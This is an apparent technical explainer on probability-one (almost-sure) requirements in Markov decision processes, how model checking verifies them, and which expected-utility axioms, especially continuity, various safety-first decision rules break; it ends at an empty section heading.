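# Almost-sure satisfaction requirements and the continuity axiom of expected utility

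## What is a probability-one requirement, and what does the continuity axiom say?

A probability-one requirement is a condition that a system's behaviour must satisfy with probability one. Runs that break the condition may exist, but their total probability must be zero. Computer scientists who verify randomised programs and protocols also call this an almost-sure requirement. The continuity axiom is one of four assumptions about preference from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived their version of expected utility theory in 1944. Roughly, it rules out any outcome so bad that a person would refuse even the smallest chance of it, whatever the gain on offer.

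Both ideas are relevant to safety rules under which no gain can offset any added risk of breaking the requirement. Whether such a rule conflicts with the axiom, and how badly, depends on the exact form of the rule and the axiom. The outcome when someone who holds the rule has to bargain with someone who does not also depends on these details.

### Systems, policies and runs

The usual model of a system that acts under uncertainty is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Qualitative Logics and Equivalences for Probabilistic Systems* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2009) defines an MDP with five components: a set of states, a finite set of actions, the actions available in each state, a transition function, and labels that mark which basic facts hold in each state. The transition function assigns to each state and action a probability distribution over the next state. For a warehouse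 robot, a state might record the positions of the robot and the people around it. The action "move forward" might lead to the intended square with probability 0.98 and, when a wheel slips, to the neighbouring one with probability 0.02.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may use the whole history, and it may randomise. A run is an infinite sequence of states. Once the policy and the MDP are fixed, every finite beginning of a run has a definite probability. *The Complexity of Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes* (2016) gives this probability as the probability of the starting state multiplied by the probability of each action the policy picks and of each transition that follows. These products determine the probabilities of sets of infinite runs.

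A specification, written φ, is a formal condition that each run either satisfies or violates. Specifications are usually written in temporal logic, which adds the time operators □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually") to ordinary logic. For example, □¬collision means "never collide", and ◇delivered means "eventually deliver the message". "Never" conditions are called safety properties, and "eventually" conditions are called liveness properties. A run violates "never collide" at a definite moment, but no finite part of a run can show that "eventually deliver" has failed, because the message could be delivered at the next step.

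The satisfaction probability p of a policy is the probability, under that policy and the given model, that the run satisfies φ.

### Sure, almost sure, and sure enough

A policy satisfies φ surely if every possible run satisfies it, where a possible run never takes a step of probability zero. It satisfies φ almost surely if p = 1. A quantitative threshold, such as p ≥ 0.999, is weaker than either.

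A coin-tossing program shows the difference between sure and almost-sure satisfaction. *Almost-Sure Termination by Guarded Refinement* (2024) uses a program that tosses a fair coin until it gets tails and then stops. The program doesn't surely stop, because the coin could come up heads forever. But the chance that the first n tosses all come up heads is 1/2ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the endless run has probability zero and the program stops almost surely.

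An event with probability zero can still happen. Suppose someone tosses the coin forever. By the same calculation, every particular infinite sequence of heads and tails has probability zero, yet one of them comes up. Probability one is therefore weaker than logical certainty.

An example from *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) shows how the threshold differs from both. A network loses each message with some fixed probability, and the sender keeps resending until one arrives. Suppose the loss rate is 0.1. A sender who gives up after three attempts fails with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, so p = 0.999, which meets the threshold but not a probability-one requirement. A sender who never gives up has p = 1, although there is still a run in which the network loses every copy.

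Requiring p = 1 does not by itself set a deadline, though. In a similar example in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015), the system reaches its goal within n steps with probability 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, which is below one for every n. If the requirement were "deliver within three attempts" instead of "eventually deliver", no sender on the lossy network could meet it with probability one.

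For safety properties, sure and almost-sure satisfaction are equivalent. *Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) states this as a known result, and it can be shown for any fixed policy. If some possible run contains a collision, the collision happens after finitely many steps. The probability of the run's beginning up to that point is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive, and p is below one. "Never collide, with probability one" therefore means that no possible run contains a collision. The same paper defines a third notion, limit-sure satisfaction, where policies can bring p arbitrarily close to one even if none reaches it. In finite MDPs, limit-sure and almost-sure satisfaction are equivalent for "never collide" and "eventually reach the goal", because if p can come arbitrarily close to one, some policy has p equal to one.

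Chatterjee and colleagues give a practical reason for requiring a probability of exactly one. A designer who settles for a lower bound has to justify the number by analysing how much failure the finished system can tolerate, which is generally hard. For a randomised scheduler, it is simpler to require that every thread of a program makes progress with probability one. Checking such a requirement also usually takes less computation, as the account of verification explains. These are reasons of convenience, and they do not show that the last thousandth of probability is worth any sacrifice. According to *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games*, designers typically keep sure satisfaction for critical requirements and use almost-sure satisfaction to get good performance in a random environment. The claim that no gain can compensate for a lower p is about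 preferences, which are the subject of utility theory.

### The four axioms

Utility theory deals with lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. A policy produces a lottery because it fixes a distribution over runs. If L and N are lotteries and α is a number between 0 and 1, the mixture αL + (1 − α)N is the lottery that yields L with probability α and N otherwise. To mix two policies, one can toss a biased coin before the system starts and follow one policy on heads and the other on tails.

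Write L ≿ M for "L is at least as good as M", L ≻ M for "L is better than M", and L ∼ M for "they are equally good". In the form that Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, use, with the letters changed, the axioms are these, for all lotteries L, M and N:

- Completeness. Any two lotteries are comparable: L ≿ M or M ≿ L.
- Transitivity. If L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N.
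- Independence. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone: for 0 < α ≤ 1, L ≿ M if and only if αL + (1 − α)N ≿ αM + (1 − α)N.
- Continuity. If L ≿ M ≿ N, then some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one: αL + (1 − α)N ∼ M for some α from 0 to 1.

The expected utility theorem states that a ranking satisfies all four if and only if there is a function u, which assigns a real number to each outcome x, such that

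L ≿ M exactly when Σ L(x)u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)u(x).

Here L(x) is the probability of x under L, and each sum is an expected utility. The function u is unique up to positive affine transformation, meaning that the functions that represent the same ranking are exactly those of the form au + b with a > 0. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. They have different zeros and degree sizes, but if one temperature difference is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit.

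Denti (2015), in the lecture notes *Expected Utility*, gives a proof that shows what continuity contributes. The proof treats the best and worst alternatives as the two ends of a scale. To measure an alternative x in between, it compares x with all the mixtures of best and worst. Some mixtures are at least as good as x, some are at most as good, and by completeness every mixture belongs to at least one of these groups. Continuity guarantees that some mixture belongs to both groups and is therefore exactly as good as x. The weight of the best alternative in that mixture is the utility of x. Independence then ensures that there is only one such weight and that the utility of a mixture of lotteries is the weighted average of their utilities. Without continuity, every mixture might be either better or worse than x, and x would then have no place on the scale.

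### Three versions of continuity

Authors state the axiom in different ways, and whether a particular ranking breaks it can depend on the version. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, gives three versions. Throughout, we assume that L ≻ M ≻ N.

The indifferent-mixture version is close to the one above: for some α strictly between 0 and 1, αL + (1 − α)N ∼ M.

The strict Archimedean version, which Fishburn takes from Jensen, mentions no indifference. It requires two weights α and β, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that

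αL + (1 − α)N ≻ M ≻ βL + (1 − β)N.

A mixture of the best and the worst is better than M if the chance of the worst is small enough, and worse than M if the chance of the best is small enough. The name refers to the Archimedean property of the real numbers, which is that enough copies of any positive number, however small, add up to more than any other number.

Herstein and Milnor's 1953 closed-set version requires the set of weights α for which αL + (1 − α)N ≿ M to be closed, and likewise the set for which M ≿ αL + (1 − α)N. A closed set contains its limits, so if every mixture in a sequence is at least as good as M and their weights converge, the mixture at the limiting weight must also be at least as good as M.

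In one of Fishburn's examples, L is winning two dollars, M is winning one dollar, and N is being executed. Under the strict version, there must be some positive chance of execution small enough that a person would accept it to win two dollars rather than take a sure dollar. Suppose someone refuses every such gamble. They rank the mixtures that give the two dollars weight 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on below the sure dollar. Because these weights converge to one, the closed-set version implies that the sure dollar is at least as good as a sure two dollars. But this person prefers two dollars to one, so their preference reverses at the limit, which the closed-set version forbids.

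The three versions are not equivalent on their own. Fishburn notes that the closed-set version implies the strict one but not the other way round. Authors combine a weaker continuity axiom with stronger versions of the other axioms, or the reverse. Herstein and Milnor, for example, assume independence only for fifty-fifty mixtures of equally good lotteries. The three versions are equivalent when completeness, transitivity and full independence also hold.

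Together with independence, the strict version implies that some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. By independence, a mixture of L and N improves as the weight on L rises, so there is a single switch point, with mixtures better than M if they put more weight on L and worse than M if they put less. If the mixture at the switch point were itself better than M, the strict version, applied to that mixture, M and N, would yield a mixture with less weight on L that is still better than M. This contradicts the fact that all mixtures below the switch point are worse than M. The same argument shows that the mixture at the switch point cannot be worse than M, so it is exactly as good.

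### Continuity in probabilities, not in amounts

The continuity axiom restricts how preferences respond to small changes in the probabilities of fixed outcomes, but not to small changes in the outcomes themselves. Hosoya (2023), in *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions*, points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs no notion of closeness between outcomes. For example, expected-utility preferences satisfy all four axioms even if the utility of money jumps from 0 below a thousand dollars to 1 at a thousand dollars and above.

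A utility function that is continuous in money requires a further assumption, and the natural one is too strong. Hosoya shows that requiring preferences to be preserved under limits of whole distributions, where outcomes as well as probabilities can change, makes utility bounded. This rules out √x and log x, which economists often use, when amounts of money are unlimited. He proposes a weaker condition that allows both.

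Under the continuity axiom, two almost identical runs can differ completely in value, so safety requirements do not conflict with the axiom on that account. For example, a robot that passes a millimetre from someone's arm satisfies "never collide", while one that touches the arm violates it.

### Satisfaction probability as a utility

Nor does the axiom stand in the way of someone who cares about nothing except p. Assign utility 1 to every run that satisfies φ and 0 to every run that violates it. The expected utility of a policy is then

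1 · p + 0 · (1 − p) = p,

and ranking policies by p is the same as ranking them by expected utility. The numbers 1 and 0 are only a choice of scale: 100 and −40 would give 140p − 40 and the same order.

Denti's measuring scale takes its simplest form here, with a satisfying run as the best outcome and a violating run as the worst. Under this ranking, every policy is equivalent to a mixture of the two, with weight p on the satisfying run. If three policies have p equal to 1, 0.999 and 0.5, the second is exactly as good as a 0.998 chance of following the first and a 0.002 chance of following the third, since 0.998 · 1 + 0.002 · 0.5 = 0.999.

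The theorem as stated covers lotteries with finitely many outcomes, but a policy may spread its probability over infinitely many runs, each with probability zero, as endless coin tossing does. Fishburn shows that the four axioms do not guarantee the expected utility formula for such lotteries. In his counterexample, the outcomes are the points between 0 and 1, and those above one half have utility 1. A ranking that counts only individual points with positive probability obeys the axioms, but it gives the uniform distribution over the upper half a value of 0, although its expected utility is 1. Fishburn restores the formula by adding a dominance axiom, which says that if a set of outcomes has probability one under L, and each outcome in the set is better than M, then L must be at least as good as M. Ranking by p satisfies this axiom, so here the formula also holds for infinite runs.

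Expected utility is also the same whether a requirement is satisfied surely or almost surely, other things being equal. A set of runs with total probability zero adds nothing to the average, whatever their finite utilities. Someone who ranks programs by p is therefore indifferent between one that always stops and one that stops unless the coin lands heads forever.

### Four rules for ranking policies

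Ranking by p is only one way to turn a requirement into a ranking, and it ignores everything else one might want from the system. Other rules add a secondary expected utility, the expected value of some second quantity such as parcels moved per hour. One rule sets a minimum for p and maximises the secondary utility. Because p is itself an expected value, this is an instance of what Shakerinava and colleagues describe as a constrained MDP. Another rule compares p first and uses the secondary utility only to break exact ties. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words by the first letter that differs.

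The table applies each rule, with p = 1 as the requirement, to four invented policies. A has p = 1 and moves 10 parcels an hour, B has p = 1 and moves 20, C has p = 0.999 and moves 500, and D has p = 0.5 and moves 900.

| Rule | How it treats policies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability rule | Ranks them by p alone | A ∼ B ≻ C ≻ D |
| Pass-or-fail rule | All policies with p = 1 are equally acceptable, all others equally unacceptable | A ∼ B ≻ C ∼ D |
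| Constrained rule | Considers only policies that meet the requirement and chooses the one with the highest secondary expected utility | Chooses B; C and D are out of consideration |
| Lexicographic rule | Ranks them by p and uses secondary expected utility only to break exact ties | B ≻ A ≻ C ≻ D |

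## How is a probability-one requirement checked, and what can change the verdict?

The pass-or-fail rule and the constrained rule both depend on whether a policy's p is exactly 1, and testing can't establish that. A robot that fails once in a million runs has about a 90% chance of completing a hundred thousand test runs without failing. Computer scientists therefore use model checking, in which an algorithm determines whether a finite model satisfies a specification φ. Quantitative model checking computes the highest p that any policy can achieve, while qualitative model checking only determines whether some policy achieves p = 1.

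The qualitative method combines the model with φ. It then finds the parts of the combined model where a run can stay forever. Finally, it computes the states from which a policy can reach the right parts with probability one.

### Combining the model with the specification

Suppose a warehouse robot must return to its dock after every alarm, which in temporal logic is □(alarm → ◇dock). The robot's position alone doesn't show whether it still has an alarm to answer. The algorithm therefore builds an automaton, a small machine that reads the run state by state and records what matters for φ. Here the automaton needs only two states, "clear" and "waiting". An alarm away from the dock moves it to "waiting", and a visit to the dock moves it back to "clear". A run satisfies φ exactly when the automaton is in "clear" infinitely often. A condition that requires infinitely many visits to some set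 of states is called a Büchi condition.

More complicated specifications need a more general kind of automaton. *Two Variable vs. Linear Temporal Logic in Model Checking and Games* (Benedikt, Lenhardt and Worrell, 2013) defines a deterministic parity automaton, in which every state has a number called its priority. The automaton accepts a run if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. In the dock example, "clear" could have priority 2 and "waiting" priority 1. "Deterministic" means that the automaton always has exactly one next move. If it had several, the right one might depend on chance events that haven't happened yet, which a policy can't foresee.

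Each state in the product of the model and the automaton pairs a model state with an automaton state, such as (aisle 3, waiting). The product keeps the model's actions and probabilities, and the automaton's state updates with each step of the run. A model with 1,000 states and an automaton with two give a product with at most 2,000 states. Whether a run of the product satisfies φ depends only on which states it visits infinitely often.

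### End components

Only certain sets of states can recur forever. Bansal and Singh (2025), in *INTERLEAVE*, define an end component as a set of states, with some of the available actions in each, such that none of these actions can lead out of the set and they provide a path from every state in the set to every other.

A policy that has entered an end component can stay there forever. If it picks at random among the component's actions, it visits every state in the component infinitely often with probability one. Conversely, under any policy, the states that a run visits infinitely often form an end component with probability one. This is because a run that takes an action infinitely often also visits, infinitely often and with probability one, any state the action can lead to, even if the chance of reaching that state is only 0.001 each time.

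The algorithm therefore looks for end components whose highest priority is even, which for the dock specification are those that contain a "clear" state. Some policy satisfies φ with probability one exactly when some policy reaches these good components with probability one.

The standard algorithm for finding end components first divides the graph into strongly connected components, the largest sets of states that all have paths to one another. It then deletes every action that could lead out of the component it starts in. These deletions may break some paths, so the algorithm repeats both steps until nothing changes. The result is the set of maximal end components, those that no larger end component contains. To find good components inside a bad one, the algorithm can remove the states whose priorities make that component bad and repeat the search.

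Bansal and Singh's algorithm deletes some of these actions earlier, while it is still dividing up the graph. They ran it on 368 standard benchmarks with a limit of 240 seconds each. It solved 19 more than the standard algorithm and was on average 3.81 times as fast on the 149 that both solved. But in the worst case, both algorithms need the same order of computation.

### Reaching a goal with probability one

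The remaining task is to find the states from which some policy reaches a goal set T with probability one. Chatterjee, de Alfaro and colleagues express the calculation as two nested loops:

1. Let Y contain every state.
2. Let X contain the goal states. Add any state that has an action whose possible outcomes all lie in Y, with at least one of them in X. Keep adding states until no more qualify.
3. If X is smaller than Y, replace Y with X and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop. Y is the answer.

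In their notation, the answer is νY.μX.(T ∪ Apre(Y, X)), where Apre(Y, X) is the set of states that have an action of the kind described in step 2. A fixed point of an operation is a set that the operation leaves unchanged. The symbol μ stands for the smallest fixed point, which the inner loop builds up from T, and ν stands for the largest, which the outer loop reaches by cutting Y down.

When the loops stop, every non-goal state in Y has an action that can't leave Y and has some chance of moving to a state that the inner loop added earlier. A policy that always takes such an action reaches the goal within n steps with at least some fixed probability ε > 0, where n is the number of states. The chance that it misses the goal in m successive blocks of n steps is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which approaches zero as m grows, so p = 1. No policy reaches the goal with probability one from a state that the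 outer loop removed. States removed in the first pass have no path to the goal, and the others can approach it only by risking a move to a state already removed.

### Running times and tools

*Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (Gaudel, Lassaigne and colleagues, 2013) credits Moshe Vardi with the first method, in 1985, for checking whether a system with both random events and choices satisfies a temporal-logic formula with probability one. In Vardi's setting, a scheduler that the designer doesn't control makes the choices, so the formula has to hold with probability one under every policy. Algorithms for when the designer makes the choices use the same kind of graph analysis as Vardi's method.

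Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis published much faster methods in 1995. For systems without choices, known as Markov chains, their method takes time linear in the size of the system and exponential in the length of the formula. For systems with choices, they removed one exponential from the running time of Vardi's method. Also in 1995, Andrea Bianco and Luca de Alfaro gave a method for PCTL*, a broader logic. On systems with choices, its running time is polynomial in the size of the system and doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

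Because specifications are usually short, the size of the model is more often the obstacle than the length of the formula. A program with 30 yes-or-no variables can have over a billion states, and each further variable doubles that number. Symbolic algorithms reduce the problem by storing and manipulating whole sets of states in compressed form instead of listing them one by one.

The classical algorithm for Büchi conditions takes time proportional to n·m in a model with n states and m transitions. *Symbolic Algorithms for Qualitative Analysis of Markov Decision Processes with Büchi Objectives* (Chatterjee, Joglekar and colleagues, 2011) gives one that takes time proportional to m√m and also works symbolically. With a million states and four million transitions, n·m is 4 trillion and m√m is 8 billion. Checking a parity condition with d priorities requires a number of such computations proportional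 to d.

PRISM and Storm are the best-known tools for this kind of analysis, and both rely on finding end components. Even when users want the numerical value of p, practical algorithms for parity conditions run the qualitative analysis first because it settles many states without numerical calculation.

### A one-in-a-million trap

Suppose a robot is trying to pick up a parcel. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01, and after a failure the robot tries again. The chance that the first n attempts all fail is 0.99ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the robot eventually succeeds with probability p = 1. On average it needs 100 attempts.

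Now suppose that each attempt also has a probability of 0.000001 of tipping the robot over, and that it can't get up again. After one attempt, the robot has succeeded, has fallen, or is back where it started. This gives

p = 0.01 + 0.989999p, so p = 0.01/0.010001 ≈ 0.9999.

p has dropped by only about one part in ten thousand, but the answer to "is p equal to 1?" has changed from yes to no. The algorithm's first pass removes the "fallen" state from Y because no path leads from there to the goal. The second pass removes the "trying" state because the robot's only action there has an outcome outside Y.

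With a better grip that succeeded on half of all attempts, p would be about 0.999998, which is still below one, so the requirement would still fail. The requirement can be met if the robot also has a slow grip that succeeds with probability 0.0001 and never causes a fall. The "trying" state then has an action whose outcomes all stay in Y, and a policy that always uses this action has p = 1, although it needs 10,000 attempts on average.

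### Only the graph of possible transitions matters

The three loop instructions and the search for end components depend only on which outcomes are possible, not on how probable they are. Chatterjee, Joglekar and colleagues point out that their algorithms depend on the graph of the model and on which states involve choice or chance, but not on the transition probabilities. If two finite models have the same possible transitions, the same states in both allow p = 1.

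Chatterjee, de Alfaro and colleagues count this as an advantage because errors in the estimated probabilities don't change the verdict. That is true if the modeller has correctly identified which transitions are possible. In the lossy network example, a sender who never gives up has p = 1 whether the loss rate is 0.1 or 0.9, so nobody has to measure the loss rate.

But the verdict depends heavily on whether the model includes a transition at all. Two engineers could agree on every probability in the robot example to five decimal places and still disagree about whether p = 1, because one of them has rounded the trap's probability down to zero. The objection is especially serious when the model omits rare events for convenience or uses probabilities estimated from data, since no finite amount of data can show that a physically possible event has probability zero.

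A robust MDP allows for uncertainty about the transition probabilities by letting each transition distribution be any member of a given set. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the maximal end components of such models. A transition may have positive probability under some permitted distributions and zero under others, so there is no single fixed graph and the algorithm has to solve linear programs.

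The restriction to finite models is also necessary. Suppose a queue has no maximum length, so its model has infinitely many states. It starts with one person, and at each step it grows by one with probability q and otherwise shrinks by one. If q is at most 1/2, the queue empties at some point with probability one. If q = 0.6, that probability is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, even though the possible transitions are the same.

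### With "never", almost sure means sure

Almost-sure satisfaction of a "never" specification implies sure satisfaction, as in the earlier collision example, because any violation happens within finitely many steps and so has a positive probability.

The argument assumes discrete transitions, where every possible step has a positive probability. If a robot is equally likely to stop at any point along a metre of track, the probability that it stops at exactly 50 centimetres is zero. The robot therefore satisfies the requirement "never stop at exactly 50 centimetres" almost surely, but not surely.

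A policy that avoids catastrophe with probability one in a discrete model makes catastrophe impossible in that model, not just very unlikely. The checking algorithm removes the catastrophic states, then removes any state where every action has some possible outcome among the removed states, and repeats this second step until nothing changes. Chatterjee, de Alfaro and colleagues describe an MDP as a game in which an opponent, rather than chance, picks among the possible outcomes. For "never" specifications, the verdict is the same under both descriptions, so requiring p = 1 means planning as if an opponent chose the outcomes.

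The same verdict, that p is below one, can apply to very different situations. If a system runs forever with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe every hour, it has about a 99.1% chance of surviving its first year and a 37% chance of surviving a million hours, but its p, the probability that it never has a catastrophe, is 0. If it faces the same hourly risk for only one hour and then shuts down safely, its p is 0.999999.

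### When every p below one is attainable, but not one itself

In some models, limit-sure satisfaction is possible but almost-sure satisfaction is not. *Concurrent Reachability Games*, by de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, illustrates this with a game called hide-or-run.

A runner is hiding behind a hill and wants to get home. An opponent has one snowball. In each round, the runner either hides or runs, and the opponent either waits or throws. Both choose at the same time.

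| | Opponent waits | Opponent throws |
|---|---|---|
| Runner hides | Another round | Runner is safe and gets home |
| Runner runs | Runner gets home | Snowball hits runner |

Let the runner run with probability ε in each round, and let the opponent throw with probability x. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games*, calculate the probability that the runner gets home as

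1 − xε/(ε + x(1 − ε)).

The runner's worst case is x = 1, where the opponent throws at once and the runner gets home with probability 1 − ε. A runner who runs with probability 0.01 in each round therefore has at least a 99% chance of getting home, and one who runs with probability 0.001 has at least a 99.9% chance.

No policy guarantees that the runner gets home with probability one. If the runner never runs, the opponent can wait forever, and the runner never gets home. Otherwise, the opponent can wait until the first round in which the runner runs with positive probability, and throw then. The guaranteed probability approaches one as ε approaches zero, but is zero at ε = 0.

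If p stands for this guaranteed probability, none of the four rules for ranking policies singles out a policy here. The probability rule has no best policy, because halving ε always gives a better one. Under the pass-or-fail rule, every policy is equally unacceptable, including running straight away. The constrained rule leaves no policies to choose from. The lexicographic rule always favours a smaller ε, whatever the delay, and against an opponent who keeps waiting the average delay is 1/ε rounds. Someone who follows this rule would keep revising the policy towards longer waits, although waiting forever is the worst policy. To choose a policy, the runner has to accept some p below one.

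De Alfaro and colleagues show how to identify the almost-sure and limit-sure states of such two-player games in quadratic time. The problem is harder for a team whose members can't coordinate their random choices. Deciding whether such a team can reach a goal almost surely is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm is known for it. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (2026) shows that the limit-sure version is also NP-complete.

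### Why finite decision processes have a best policy

In a finite MDP, a policy can achieve the highest possible p for a reachability or parity condition without randomising or remembering the past. It only has to assign one action to each state of the product. There are finitely many such policies (3⁵⁰ for 50 states with three actions each), so a best policy under the probability rule always exists. If policies can bring p arbitrarily close to one, the best policy therefore achieves p = 1.

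The runner, by contrast, has to randomise, because a predictable runner is easy to hit, and there are infinitely many values of ε to choose from. If the players took turns instead of moving simultaneously, the gap would disappear, because almost-sure and limit-sure winning coincide in turn-based games, even those that involve chance (*A survey of stochastic omega regular games*).

An MDP with finitely many states can still have the gap if it has infinitely many actions. In an example from Kiefer and colleagues, the actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … carry catastrophe risks of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, much as a vehicle might always be able to drive a little more slowly. A policy that starts with a₁₀ and moves to the next safer action at every step has a total risk of at most 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%, and starting further along the list makes the risk as small as one likes. But the first action always carries some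 risk, so no policy has p = 1. A policy that repeats the same action forever has p = 0.

Even with finitely many states and actions, the gap can return when a second specification must hold surely. *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* (Chatterjee and Piterman, 2018) gives an example in which each attempt to reach a goal succeeds with probability 1/2. The system can also give up, which ends the attempts but misses the goal. The first specification is to reach the goal, and the second is to stop trying at some point. A policy that gives up after N failed attempts is sure to stop, and it reaches the goal with probability 1 − 1/2ᴺ. A policy that never gives up reaches the goal almost surely, but it violates the second specification because it could keep trying forever. The policy has to count its attempts, and N can be any number, so there is no longer a finite list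 of policies to choose from. Each additional attempt raises the probability of reaching the goal, so the probability rule again has no best policy among those that are sure to stop.

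## Which axioms of expected utility does a probability-one requirement break?

Which axioms a hard requirement breaks depends on the decision rule. The lexicographic rule breaks only continuity, the probability rule breaks no axioms, and the constrained rule breaks both independence and continuity. The pass-or-fail rule breaks independence, and it also breaks continuity under some versions of that axiom but not others.

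| Rule | Independence | Continuity: indifferent mixture | Continuity: strict | Continuity: closed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability rule | Satisfies | Satisfies | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| Pass-or-fail rule | Breaks | Satisfies | Satisfies, vacuously | Breaks |
| Constrained rule | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks |
| Lexicographic rule | Satisfies | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks |

Shakerinava and colleagues show that a strict priority for safety breaks continuity, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that constrained decision processes in general can break both axioms. The remaining entries, including those that separate the three versions of continuity, follow from the definitions by the short proofs below and do not come from a published source.

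The constrained rule doesn't compare policies that fail the requirement, so we assume for now that all such policies are equally bad and worse than every policy that meets it. Each of the four rules then ranks policies by one number, or by two numbers in a fixed order of priority, so all four satisfy completeness and transitivity.

The proofs use the fact that the mixture αL + (1 − α)N has satisfaction probability αp(L) + (1 − α)p(N). The secondary expected utility, v, averages in the same way. Since p can't exceed 1, a mixture that gives both policies positive weight has p = 1 only if both policies do.

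Three warehouse policies serve as examples. Fast has p = 1 and moves 20 parcels an hour, Slow has p = 1 and moves 10, and Crash has p = 0 and moves none.

### The probability rule

As the first section showed, ranking by p is the same as ranking by an expected utility, so it satisfies every axiom. We can also check independence directly. When L and M are each mixed with the same N, keeping weight α, the difference between their satisfaction probabilities shrinks from p(L) − p(M) to α(p(L) − p(M)). The difference keeps its sign and is zero only if it was zero before, so independence holds.

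Continuity holds in the earlier example of policies with p equal to 1, 0.999 and 0.5, because a mixture of the best and worst policies with a weight of 0.998 on the best is exactly as good as the middle one. Slightly more weight on the best makes the mixture better than the middle policy and slightly less makes it worse, so the strict version holds too. The closed-set version also holds, because the mixtures at least as good as the middle policy have weights from 0.998 to 1, those at most as good have weights from 0 to 0.998, and both intervals include their endpoints. Other values of p change only the weight at which the ranking switches.

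### The pass-or-fail rule

Suppose one policy has p = 1 and another has p = 0.9. Only the first is acceptable, so it is strictly preferred. Mixing each half and half with Crash gives p = 0.5 and p = 0.45. Both mixtures are unacceptable, so they tie. This violates independence, which requires the first mixture to be strictly preferred too.

This rule satisfies both the strict and indifferent-mixture versions of continuity. The strict version applies only when L ≻ M ≻ N, which can't happen in a ranking with two levels. The form of the indifferent-mixture version that Shakerinava and colleagues use also covers ties, but M is then tied with either L or N, and putting all the weight on the tied policy gives the required mixture.

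Herstein and Milnor's closed-set version applies to any three lotteries, even if some of them are tied. Mixtures of Fast and Crash that give Fast weight 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on are all unacceptable, so the pass-or-fail rule treats each as exactly as good as a policy with p = 0.9. The weights converge to 1, so the closed-set version implies that Fast is no better than that policy. But the rule ranks Fast higher, because Fast is acceptable and the policy isn't. The rule is therefore an example of the difference Fishburn notes between the strict and closed-set versions.

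Which axiom a probability-one requirement breaks depends on the axiom system. Jensen's axioms combine full independence with strict continuity, and the pass-or-fail rule breaks only independence in that system. Herstein and Milnor's independence axiom is weaker, requiring only that equally good lotteries remain equally good after a fifty-fifty mixture with a third. The pass-or-fail rule satisfies this axiom because two acceptable policies either both remain acceptable after the mixture or both become unacceptable, while two unacceptable policies remain unacceptable. The constrained rule satisfies it for the same reason. In Herstein and Milnor's system, the pass-or-fail, constrained and lexicographic rules therefore all violate only continuity.

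### Three options that break continuity

Under the lexicographic rule, Fast ≻ Slow ≻ Crash. A mixture of Fast and Crash that gives Fast weight α has p = α. The mixture ranks below Slow for every α below 1, and above Slow when α = 1, because it is then Fast itself. No weight makes the mixture exactly as good as Slow, so the indifferent-mixture version fails. The strict version fails because no mixture that includes Crash is better than Slow. The closed-set version fails because the set of weights at which the mixture is no better than Slow is [0, 1), which is not closed.

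The same proof works for the constrained rule, since every mixture that includes Crash is non-compliant.

Shakerinava and colleagues state this pattern as an axiom they call Safety First. Under this axiom, some outcome is so bad that any lottery with a positive chance of it is worse than every lottery with no chance of it. To prove that such an outcome violates continuity, they use two safe lotteries and the unsafe outcome, as in the warehouse example.

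The third option doesn't have to be a certain disaster. Suppose it is a policy with p = 0.999 that moves 500 parcels an hour, and a mixture selects this policy with probability 0.001 and Fast otherwise. The mixture has p = 0.999999 and moves 20.48 parcels an hour on average. The lexicographic rule still ranks the mixture below Slow, which moves 10 parcels an hour.

The strict priority of p over v breaks continuity even when the probabilities are below one. If Fast and Slow both had p = 0.5, any mixture of Fast with a policy with lower p would still rank below Slow. Without a secondary goal, a probability-one requirement gives either the probability rule or the pass-or-fail rule, and the pass-or-fail rule breaks continuity only in the closed-set version.

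Independence holds under the lexicographic rule because v, like p, averages when policies are mixed. Mixing L and M with the same N multiplies the gap in p and the gap in v by the same positive α. If L and M differ in p, the mixtures differ in p in the same direction, so the ranking is unchanged. If L and M are tied on p, the mixtures are also tied on p, and comparing them on v gives the same ranking as before.

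*An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) describes an investor who ranks gambles in this way, an example taken from the economist John Chipman. The investor first minimises the probability of ruin, then maximises expected wealth among gambles with the same probability of ruin. The first utility function is 0 for ruin and 1 for every other level of wealth, so its expected value is p for the specification "avoid ruin". Hausner's theorem, explained in the next section, shows that every ranking that satisfies all the axioms except continuity has a representation of this general kind.

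Blume and colleagues add that preferences defined by whether a constraint is met can always be represented lexicographically. This is true if any function may supply the first number, but not if that number must be an expected utility and the constraint applies to the whole lottery. Fast meets the requirement that p equal 1, while Crash and the half-and-half mixture of Fast and Crash both fail it. No expected utility gives the mixture the same value as Crash while giving Fast a higher one. The pass-or-fail and constrained rules are therefore not lexicographic expected utilities, although one can write both with numbers compared in order.

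### Constrained decision processes in general

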